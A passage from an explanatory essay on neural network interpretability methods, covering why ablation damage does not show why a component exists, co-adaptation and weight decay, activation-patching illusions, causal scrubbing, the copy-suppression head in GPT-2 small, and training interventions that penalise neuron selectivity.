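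Drori also pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 performed well on the original sentences, but many of those circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender.

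Normalisation explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the network's activations, and normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. Keeping the normalisation divisor at its original value made the circuits much larger, and it helped with same-gender names in one model but made things worse in another. Drori also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation in Gao's method, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against choosing circuits for their size and score than against sparse models.

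In a reply to Drori, another researcher explained that, more generally, a pruning search with enough parts to choose from can delete several important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. The researcher suggested using a second search to find which parts outside the circuit do the most damage when ablated. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation should then fail, because the second search can restore some of the deleted parts and leave the others out.

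## Why a rise in loss does not show why a component exists

Suppose a researcher has avoided all of these problems, and ablating a head still raises the loss. It is tempting to conclude that training produced the head because the head lowers the loss. For any component C, that argument runs as follows:

1. Removing C from the finished network raises the loss.
2. So the finished network depends on C.
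3. So C lowered the loss during training.
4. So C exists because it lowered the loss.

If a careful ablation damages a network's performance, we can safely infer that the network depends on the ablated component, because dependence means little more than that. The other two inferences can both be wrong.

### Other components adjust to C

The finished network may depend on C even if C never lowered the loss, because the rest of the network changed while C was there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, made this point about neurons that respond to a single class of image. They wrote that ablation removes a neuron from a network "whose training process assumed the presence of that neuron". Ablation can't show whether the network had to learn such neurons, so they ran experiments that discouraged the network from learning them during training.

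Co-adaptation is the adjustment of other components to a given one. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used the term for units that help only when several specific other units are present. They used dropout to keep units from relying on one another, but most components are trained without such a safeguard. A radio's designer chooses the other parts to suit a resistor, which is why Gregory's radio howls when the resistor is removed. Training likewise fits a network's other weights to C, whether or not C was useful to begin with.

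Researchers sometimes deliberately make a network depend on components that training did not shape. *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) froze whole parts of a transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest to work with them. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) froze the weights that determine where each head attends. The models still predicted text competitively, and some heads learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and use what followed it. Deleting the frozen weights after training would presumably raise the loss a lot, but no effect on the loss can explain their values, because they were set at random and never changed.

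The last step, from "C lowered the loss" to "C exists because it lowered the loss", can fail even when C was useful all along, because C may be a by-product or an accident of its random initialization. For example, the quotation head could have lowered the loss on closing quotation marks from the start, even though training formed it entirely in response to errors on brackets.

### A component that never helped

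A made-up network with two weights shows how dependence can arise without any benefit. The network receives two numbers, *x* and *z*, and should output *x*. The other number is a distraction, equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The network's prediction is

*x* + (*a* + *b*)*z*

and its squared error is (*a* + *b*)², since *z*² is always 1. The component in question is *b*, which stays at −3 throughout, like the frozen attention weights. The other weight, *a*, starts at 0 and learns by gradient descent.

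At the start, the error is (0 − 3)² = 9. Without *b* it would be 0, so *b* only increases the error. The slope of the error with respect to *a* is 2(*a* + *b*) = −6, so training raises *a*. With a step size of 0.1, *a* goes from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and approaches 3, where the error is 0.

Now a researcher ablates *b* in the finished network:

- Zero ablation leaves the prediction *x* + 3*z*, and the error is 9.
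- Mean ablation gives the same result, because the average of *bz* is 0. No other constant would do less damage.
- Resample ablation takes *bz* from another input. Half the time *z* has the same value there and the error stays at 0. Otherwise the error is (3 + 3)² = 36, so the average is 18.

All three methods correctly show that the network depends on *b*. But a network trained without *b* starts with an error of 0 and stays there, so *b* never gives its network an advantage over that one during training. Removing *b* does damage only because *a* has grown to cancel it, and *a*'s effect remains when *b* is gone.

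A researcher who studied the finished network more closely might report that *b* exists to cancel the interference from *a*. This would correctly describe what *b* does but get the history backwards. The final weights, 3 and −3, fit both accounts equally well, and removing *a* alone also raises the loss by 9. Removing both leaves the loss unchanged, which suggests that they only offset each other. In a real network, though, the role of *a* might be spread over thousands of weights, and the researcher wouldn't know which ones to remove with *b*.

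### Three baselines

The claim that a component "reduces the loss" compares a network with the component to one without it. There are at least three candidates for the second network, and they give three different answers for *b*.

| Baseline | Network without the component | Result for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Removed now | The finished network after ablation | Error is 9 higher without *b* |
| Absent at the time | The network at an earlier moment in training, with the component ablated then | At the start, error is 9 lower without *b* |
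| Trained without | A network that never had the component | No difference at the end |

The "absent at the time" baseline depends on when in training it is measured. When *a* reaches 1.5, the error is 2.25 with or without *b*, and after that, ablating *b* increases the error. A researcher who ablates a component at an old checkpoint therefore needs a checkpoint from when the component was forming, before much else had adjusted to it.

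Ablating a component can hurt a network much more than training it without that component. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured how much networks that label every position along a genome gain from the blocks of layers that bring in information from distant positions. On simulated genomes, ablating those blocks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, but training a network without them lowered it by only 4.2. On real human genomes, the drops were 29.2 and 1.8 points. Under ablation, networks also seemed to rely on the blocks far more when the task was harder, but this trend almost vanished in the networks trained without them.

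Most of this gap arose because each block contained a normalisation step that averaged over the whole sequence, which gave every position a summary of the rest. Ablating the blocks removed much of that summary too, whereas a network trained without them learned to get it from its remaining normalisation steps. When Tian used normalisation that didn't span the sequence, ablation raised the loss only 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as training without the blocks did. Ablating a component can therefore be a fair guide to the effect of training without it, but nobody could have told from the ablation results alone when it was.

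There is also a way to keep accounts throughout training. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, credit each weight at each step with

(∂*L*/∂*w*) · Δ*w*

which is approximately how much that weight's movement changed the loss on the whole training set. With a finer approximation that they use in practice, the credits add up almost exactly to the total change in loss. In the two-weight example, *a* gets credit for the entire drop of 9 and *b* gets none, because it never moved.

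They tried this on ResNet-20, an image classifier. In ten training runs with stochastic gradient descent, the changes to its first and last layers consistently raised the loss overall, while the changes to every other layer lowered it. The trained classifier needs its last layer, since every answer passes through it, yet freezing that layer at its random starting values lowered the final loss. Freezing the first layer did not, because neighbouring layers then contributed less. Some of the other networks they tested had no harmful layers, and the credits concern a layer's changes rather than its presence. But the ResNet-20 results show that a network can depend completely on a layer whose changes during training raised the loss.

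### Weight decay and the case for maintenance

A critic could fairly object that the example is rigged, because *b* can't change. In a real network, training can shrink a weight that does no good, and developers usually make sure it does so by adding weight decay:

*w* ← *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w* + λ*w*)

Here λ sets how strongly each weight shrinks.

Suppose *b* can learn too. Its slope is the same as *a*'s, so both rise together until *a* is 1.5, *b* is −1.5 and the error is 0. Without decay they would stay there, and removing *b* would raise the error to 2.25. With decay, as long as they shrink together, their sum stays at 0, so the error does not counteract the decay and both fade to 0. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes the same process in networks that learn a form of arithmetic. Once such a network fits its training data, decay removes weight in directions that leave its outputs on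 those data unchanged.

The objection has a general form. Stochastic gradient descent with weight decay is equivalent to ordinary stochastic gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, explain. Once training has settled, the two terms in the update cancel on average:

∂*L*/∂*w* = −λ*w*

Now scale all of C's weights up by a small fraction ε. The loss changes by about

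ε · Σ *w* · ∂*L*/∂*w* = −ελ · Σ *w*²

If any weight in a component C is nonzero, making C slightly stronger would lower the loss, and making it slightly weaker would raise it. If C had no such effect, weight decay would have removed it.

This is a good argument for a maintenance claim, and it doesn't require an ablation, but it concerns the total loss. To claim that training kept the quotation head because of its effect on closing quotation marks, a researcher would have to compute the slope for those tokens separately and show that they account for most of the support.

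McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, measured this kind of support directly. Massive activations are a handful of values inside a language model that are often thousands of times larger than the rest and barely change from one text to another. For the weights that produce one of them, the paper defines a maintaining force:

*G* = −(Σ *w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*) / Σ *w*²

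*G* is the rate at which the loss alone would make the weights grow. Under plain gradient descent, the weights grow if *G* is above λ and shrink if it is below, so *G* equals λ once they have settled.

In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, *G* was around 0.0001 for the largest activations, a hundredth of the decay strength of 0.01. By that measure, they should have been disappearing. But developers train most language models with AdamW, which divides each slope by a running measure of its recent size, so a small but steady slope can have a large effect. After this rescaling, the force on the large activations was above the decay strength, while the force on randomly chosen ones was near zero. The loss does seem to sustain the large activations as a group, with considerable help from the optimiser. But the forces on those that survived overlapped with the forces on those that later collapsed,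 so McClendon and colleagues couldn't explain why training kept the ones it did.

### Where the weight-decay argument stops

Weight decay takes time. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) derives a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, over which a weight with nothing to sustain it shrinks to 37 percent of its size. With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay λ of 0.1, that is about 33,000 steps. In the two-weight example, removing *b* after 33,000 steps would still raise the loss by about 0.3. With the weaker decay of 0.01 and the same learning rate, the same shrinkage would take about 333,000 steps, more than twice the length of Pythia's training.

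*Straight to Zero* (2025) calls 0.1 a typical decay strength for language models, but warns that the timescale is only a rough guide when the learning rate changes, as it usually does. If the learning rate fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, with λ at 0.1, a useless weight would end at *e*^(−1.5), or 22 percent, of its original size. The delay also appears in what models learn. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained transformers that first memorised their data and later generalised, and found that the time between the two grew in proportion to 1/(ηλ).

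Training may therefore stop long before it settles. Even when the sizes of the weights have settled, the loss may not be what sustains them. Each batch of data gives a slightly different slope, and the resulting random steps tend to make weights larger. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate that under AdamW this noise alone can hold a weight at a typical size of

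√(η / 2λ)

which is about 0.04 for the values above. They also point out that normalisation can make the overall size of a set of weights irrelevant to the network's output. Scaling such weights up leaves the loss exactly as it was, so their survival is no evidence that training kept them for their effect.

The equation for settled weights also applies to only one training method. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges when it uses all the data at every step, it reaches a point that meets the conditions for a minimum of the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in size. The loss has zero slope with respect to any weight below that limit, which is 10 when λ is 0.1. Chen and colleagues propose skipping decay wherever it would oppose the optimiser's own step, which also leaves a slope of zero once training settles. For networks trained in these ways, a researcher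 should measure the force on a component's weights instead of inferring it from the component's survival.

Even if it holds, the argument does not show why C arose. A component that arose by accident and later became useful would resist decay just as well as one that arose because it was useful. The argument also does not show that the task requires C, because it only compares C with a slightly weaker C in the same network. A network that never developed C might do just as well.

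A trained model can depend heavily on massive activations even though a similar model can perform just as well without them. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set four of these activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B. The model's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69 to 37 percent, and it could no longer predict ordinary text. Setting them to their average values instead barely affected performance, so the model needs them only as constants. The team then trained a version of GPT-2 with a built-in constant in each attention layer. This version developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard GPT-2.

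Massive activations also draw attention towards the tokens that carry them, usually the first one in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, takes the GPT-2 result as confirmation that models learn these sinks to make up for the missing constant. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), models whose design eliminated the sinks did better on general tasks. The survey's explanation is a plausible origin claim, but the evidence for it comes from changing the network's design and retraining, and the collapse of LLaMA2-7B could not have provided that evidence.

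### How much an ablation should change your mind

An ablation result still counts for something. How much depends on how likely the result would be if the origin claim were false:

odds after = odds before × P(damage if the claim is true) / P(damage if the claim is false)

Suppose a researcher assigns a 50 percent probability to the claim that the quotation head arose because it lowered the loss on closing marks. If the claim is true, ablating the head would probably do damage, say with a probability of 75 percent. If the head arose for some other reason, the rest of the network may still have adapted to it, so the probability of damage might be 50 percent. Finding damage then multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5 and raises its probability from 50 to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but the multiplier will usually be modest because co-adaptation makes damage likely under almost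 any history.

Finding no damage would lower the probability to 33 percent. This is also weak evidence, because self-repair can make an ablation understate a component's importance, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) stresses, and because a component that was once useful may no longer be. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) followed one attention head that helped with a task early in training. By step 32,000, removing it improved the result. The head could well have arisen because it helped, but ablating it in the later network would have suggested the opposite.

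An ablation is strong evidence when its result would be surprising under the rival accounts, as it can be when it confirms a detailed prediction. Suppose a researcher predicts that removing the head will harm closing marks only in long quotations, and that the model will choose the wrong kind of mark only where quotations are nested. If that exact pattern has a probability of 30 percent under the origin claim and 3 percent otherwise, finding it raises the claim's probability from 50 to 91 percent. An accident would rarely produce this pattern, but a head built to match nested brackets might, so the researcher has to include that rival when estimating the 3 percent.

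A rise in loss is the strongest evidence when the rest of the model could not adapt to the component. Developers sometimes freeze a model and train only a small added module, whose output starts at zero. Removing the module later returns the model to exactly what it was before, so the rise in loss equals the drop from training the module. All three baselines are then the same network. By contrast, an attention head in an ordinary language model forms while every other weight is also changing.

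## Testing what a component does once it is known to matter

After a careful ablation has shown that the model needs the quotation head, a researcher still has to find out which operation the head performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats a description of a component's role as a hypothesis to be tested in a separate step. A good test checks for a result that would occur if the description were true but not if the component did something else.

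Suppose the claim is that the head signals that a quotation is open. It might instead signal that anything is open, including a bracket, or it might add a nearly constant amount that later layers rely on. Zeroing the head could harm closing quotation marks in all three cases. The three accounts make different predictions when the researcher copies the head's output into a text where nothing is open:

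| What the head might do | Output copied from inside a quotation | Output copied from inside a bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Signal an open quotation | Closing quotation mark becomes more likely | Little change |
| Signal anything open | Closing marks of both kinds become more likely | Closing marks of both kinds become more likely |
| Add a constant | Little change | Little change |

Even with the result in the top row, the head might raise the score of the closing mark directly, without any later layer using a signal from it. Blocking the head's connections to later layers would help to distinguish this from the case where a later layer does use its signal.

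### Four tests of an attention head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested role claims in versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights. The prompts came from five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. Questions about facts, such as capital cities, served as a control. There were four tests:

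1. Necessity: does zeroing the head harm one family of prompts more than the others?
2. Decodability: can a simple classifier tell from the head's output what the prompt is asking for?
3. Same-prompt repair: after an ablation, how much of the damage disappears when the head's normal output is put back at only some positions in the text?
4. Transfer: if the head's output from a prompt asking for one operation is copied into a matched prompt asking for another, does the model switch operations?

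In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family (counting the factual questions), Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal mainly harmed performance on the intended family. Classifiers could identify the family from the selected heads' outputs with 76 to 93 percent accuracy. But they did at least as well with heads drawn at random from the same layers, so being able to decode the family from a head's output is weak evidence that the model relies on that head.

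Qwen's clock-time questions looked like the best case for claiming that a head has a particular role. Ablating the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which cut its probability to about 15 percent of the original. No other question family lost more than 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's output at prompt positions repaired 82 percent of the damage from ablating that head, compared with only 6 percent at answer positions. The head therefore matters while the model processes the question, and one might conclude that it carries the information about whether to add or subtract.

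Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding time into a matched prompt about subtracting it. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. In a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, it rose even more, by 1.338, so the first increase was not evidence that the head had transferred addition. Wrong answers and answers in impossible formats also became more likely. The head's output was carrying over general context from the source prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

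Eight heads or sets of heads passed the repair test and went on to the transfer test, but none passed the transfer test cleanly. Restoring one Llama head's output over the prompt repaired all the damage on number-property questions, but copying that output into another prompt changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001.

The transfer tests covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. Each family had only 25 prompts with fixed templates, and an operation could be carried by neurons or by many heads together, which these tests would miss. A failed transfer also means little unless the method can detect a transferable operation when there is one. Quirke ran two positive controls to check this:

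- In Qwen, adding a direction already known to carry a task raised success from 26.7 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task unclear. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.
- In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar edit raised the rate of switching operations from 4 to 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for the strongest control. This worked in one of three training runs. The other two runs had not formed a compact signal that could be moved.

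Neither control shows that the method would detect an operation performed by an attention head in a large model prompted to do something else. Quirke accepts this and doesn't conclude that such heads are absent.

A head can also have a role without passing the transfer test. If a head brings the starting hour to where later layers use it, moving its output shouldn't turn subtraction into addition. Quirke's results count against the claim that these heads select the operation, but they don't rule out other roles.

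### An edit that opens its own path

A transfer can also succeed for the wrong reason. Quirke usually copied a head's whole output, but researchers who think of features as directions often change a component's activations along only one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such an edit can change the output through a path the network doesn't normally use.

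Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* through three neurons:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂ + 1 · *h*₃ = *x*

Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. *h*₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and *h*₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1, so the neurons are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. Setting *h*₃ to 5 does this. The researcher could also edit the direction midway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. This edit adds 2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂, which raises their sum from 1 to 5, its value when the input is 5. The neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as intended, even though neither *h*₁ nor *h*₂ normally carries the signal to the output. The edit works because the disconnected neuron, *h*₁, supplies the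 difference between the two inputs and the dormant neuron, *h*₂, passes it on to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where the model has to track whether the repeated name came first or second. They studied the block of neurons in the ninth layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little. They used gradient descent to search for a direction in these neurons' activations that would push the model towards the wrong name when the value along it was copied from a sentence with the names in the other order. On new sentences with different names, editing this direction reduced the correct name's logit lead by 46.7 percent.

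The block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space can't affect anything later. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of their direction, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. When they replaced the whole block's activations, the correct name's lead grew by 8 percent. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

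The same search also succeeded in finding a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Editing that direction reduced the correct name's lead by 140.7 percent, so the wrong name now led on average. The reduction was 127.5 percent when the edit left out the part of the direction that the name-copying heads can't read, and 123.6 percent when the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at that point.

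Several developers of the search method replied. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a poor test because it can reject a correct direction. In the three-neuron network, for example, the *h*₃ direction keeps only 20 percent of its effect afterward.

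The 20 percent figure comes from leaving the direction shorter after removing part of it. By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction would keep 40 percent of its effect. If we rescale both directions to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, both keep their full effect. Either way, the test can't pick out the right direction in this small network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves warned that the distinction is artificial there, because describing the same network with rotated axes swaps the two directions' roles.

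The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues point out that the edit changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, and consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components contribute to the answer, so one that nearly halves the correct name's lead over the wrong one is important even if it can't change the answer alone. The edit clearly had an effect. The average lead was about 3.5 logits, which makes the correct name 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and reducing that lead by 46.7 percent makes it only about 6 times as likely.

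Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument against a second experiment, in which the original team fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may simply force the answer "Rome".

The edit to the whole block is the strongest evidence that the ninth-layer neurons don't normally supply the name's position. If they did, replacing all their activations should have favoured the wrong name. Two directions in the block could both carry the position and cancel out, but then the block would still contribute nothing overall. A researcher who edits one direction should therefore also replace the whole component's output and check whether the effect remains.

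### Comparing circuits with random ones

Role claims about a circuit also assume that the researcher has picked out the right parts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for this and applied them to six circuits. Two were built into small transformers by hand, so the correct answer was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The strict tests ask whether:

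- the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on any given example (equivalence)
- the model's performance without the circuit is statistically unrelated to its normal performance (independence)
- every connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random (minimality)

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
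| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the full model. An explanation that assigns a function to every connection in those circuits is therefore probably too detailed.

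Even so, the circuits did much better than random ones. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones to test whether it would beat at least 90 percent of all such circuits. To pass at the 5 percent significance level, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100. The Mary and John circuit and the later-year circuit matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections.

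Damage from removal was a less reliable guide. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more harm than removing random connections outside that circuit. But for the Mary and John and later-year tasks, removing the circuit also did more harm than removing every connection in the model, when the replacement values came from similar sentences. If damage measured how much of the mechanism was missing, removing every connection should do at least as much harm as removing the circuit. The pattern disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

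Passing the equivalence or independence test doesn't rule out a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often either test would miss one. None of the tests shows which operation the parts perform, so the name-copying heads could pass all of them even if the description of what they do were wrong.

### Replacing whatever should not matter

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests the description of what a component does. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of what each important part of the network computes and which other parts it uses. The method then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the diagram is correct.

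In Redwood's example, a network receives three numbers, and the diagram gives three of its parts a job. Part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D combines the answers to see whether either is. Part C does nothing relevant. If this is right, two kinds of replacement should be harmless:

- For the input (5, 6, 7), A's output can come from the input (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
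- C's output can come from any input at all.

The method replaces many activations at once with activations from other inputs, working back from the output to the input, and measures how much worse the model performs. It replaces activations instead of deleting parts because the claim being tested is that certain information doesn't matter, not that the model would work without those parts.

A researcher could replace the quotation head's output with its output from other texts in which a quotation is also open. If the head signals only that a quotation is open, the model should do about as well as before. If performance drops, the head also carries something else the model uses, such as whether the quotation began with a single or double mark, and an ordinary ablation would not have revealed this.

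*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test on heads that continue repeated sequences, such as by helping a model predict "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". A simple explanation based on earlier work accounted for only 35 percent of the loss in a two-layer model, where 100 percent would mean that replacing what the explanation treats as irrelevant did no harm. A somewhat more general explanation accounted for 89 percent. The simple explanation left out information that the heads were using, though it had seemed convincing.

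A high score can still be misleading. The explanation that every detail of the network matters passes trivially, because it allows no replacements. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average loss. In a model that Redwood had trained to recognise balanced brackets, one explanation recovered 72 percent of the loss, but the loss was still 1.22, worse than the 0.57 from always predicting the overall frequency of balanced sequences. Researchers should therefore report the score alongside the loss and the results on individual examples.

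Geiger (2025) places causal scrubbing, activation patching and searches for directions within one framework, causal abstraction. In this framework, a simpler description fits a network if matching changes to both have matching effects.

### A head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) makes one of the best-supported claims about the role of a single head. Head 10.7, in the eleventh layer of GPT-2 small, had puzzled researchers because it worked against the correct name in the Mary and John task. Some heads had also seemed to work against continuing repeated sequences, and 10.7 turned out to do this more than any other head in the model. Someone who had studied only one of these tasks might have given the head a role specific to that task.

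McDougall and colleagues propose that one operation explains both results. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

They tested each step using the head's weights:

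- If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, attending to a token should lower that token's score more than almost any other. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the token was among the ten whose scores fell most.
- If the head looks for the word that the model is about to predict, a prediction should draw its attention to that same word. This happened for 95.7 percent of the vocabulary.

The head might instead just match identical words. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the representation of a predicted word with that of a word the model had read. The matches became much weaker, so the head seems to respond specifically to predictions.

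They then removed everything the head did apart from copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and kept only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. To see how much of the head's effect remained, they calculated

share explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(whole effect removed)

Here *D* is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from normal and is zero if they don't change. The head's direct effect on the output accounted for most of its effect on the loss, so the calculation covers only the direct effect. On ordinary web text, copy suppression explained 76.9 percent of this direct effect.

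The percentage depends on the measure. Copy suppression accounted for 82 percent of the head's average reduction in loss, but only 45 percent of the size of its effects when helpful and harmful changes both counted as positive. Similar restrictions preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, so 76.9 percent is less impressive than it sounds, although no other head in the last three layers scored higher. The account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

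The claim about the head's role is still persuasive because it makes predictions about the head's weights as well as its behaviour, and it holds across ordinary text. Copy suppression also explains part of the self-repair in the Mary and John task.

McDougall and colleagues leave open why the head formed. It may have formed to make the model less overconfident, since removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. It may have formed to correct the crude copying of other heads. Or it may have formed to counter a tendency to repeat the current word, which arises because GPT-2 uses the same table of weights to read and predict words. That last explanation can't explain every case, because weaker copy suppression also appears in Pythia models, which use separate tables. To test the crude-copying explanation, McDougall and colleagues suggest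 checking across checkpoints whether such heads form when other heads start to copy.

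## Changing the training to test why a component is there

Researchers need a training intervention to find out why a component such as head 10.7 formed, or why later training kept it. Such an intervention prevents, delays or promotes a component or property while the network learns.

In most training interventions, researchers suppress a component and check whether the network ends up worse. To test a claim about why a component formed, they need to remove its supposed benefit instead and check whether the component still forms.

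### Small lizards and frozen bacteria

Biologists test whether a trait is useful by altering it and measuring how well the animals do. In 1992 Barry Sinervo and colleagues studied whether side-blotched lizards benefit from hatching large. Healthy mothers might lay bigger eggs and also pass on other advantages, so comparing natural hatchlings would not have isolated the effect of size. The team instead produced small hatchlings by drawing yolk out of some eggs with a syringe, and large ones by removing some of a female's developing eggs so that she put more yolk into the rest. When they released the hatchlings and counted the survivors, the larger ones had often survived better, although the advantage varied. This is evidence about what selection favours now, which bears on why a trait persists, but it doesn't show how the lizards' usual size first evolved.

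Experimental evolution comes closer to testing claims about origins. Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving since 1988, starting from the same ancestral strain, and his laboratory freezes a sample of each every 500 generations. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical in the broth that the others couldn't use. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported thawing ancestors from different generations and letting them evolve again. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later gave rise to new citrate feeders, so the ability depended on some earlier change.

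A checkpoint is the equivalent of a frozen ancestor in an evolution experiment. A researcher can restart training from it with a different loss or different data, and can repeat this from several checkpoints to find out when in training the change matters.

### Neurons that respond to one class

The fullest example of this approach concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. To measure this, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed an index from neuroscience:

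selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the neuron. A neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score, so the index doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes.

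Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks rely most on their selective neurons, and found that ablating more selective neurons did not generally do more damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The team ablated neurons by setting their activations to zero. In these classifiers, that did less damage than using the average activation, but Li and Janson found the opposite in GPT-2 small.

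Leavitt and Morcos describe other ablation studies with mixed results. In one, removing neurons in groups made selectivity look useful, perhaps because several neurons carried the same information. In another, ablating a selective neuron hurt some classes and helped others, so overall accuracy barely changed.

### A penalty from the start of training

To find out whether networks need to learn selective neurons at all, Leavitt and Morcos changed the loss:

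loss = usual loss − α · *S*

*S* is the network's average selectivity, excluding the final layer, which predicts the class. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different seeds for each value of α.

With normal training, ResNet18, an 18-layer classifier, reached 51.57 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and had an average selectivity of 0.35. Penalizing selectivity with α at −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60 percent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with normal training. Only stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level.

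Reducing selectivity in two other networks did not improve accuracy, but it did little harm. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 20-fold with a loss of around 2 percentage points. In VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the weakest setting tested.

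A network might have avoided the penalty by spreading each class signal over several neurons, so that no single neuron looked selective but some direction in activation space still was. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two layers they examined, where it hardly changed. A second measure, the share of a neuron's top images that belong to a single class, also fell.

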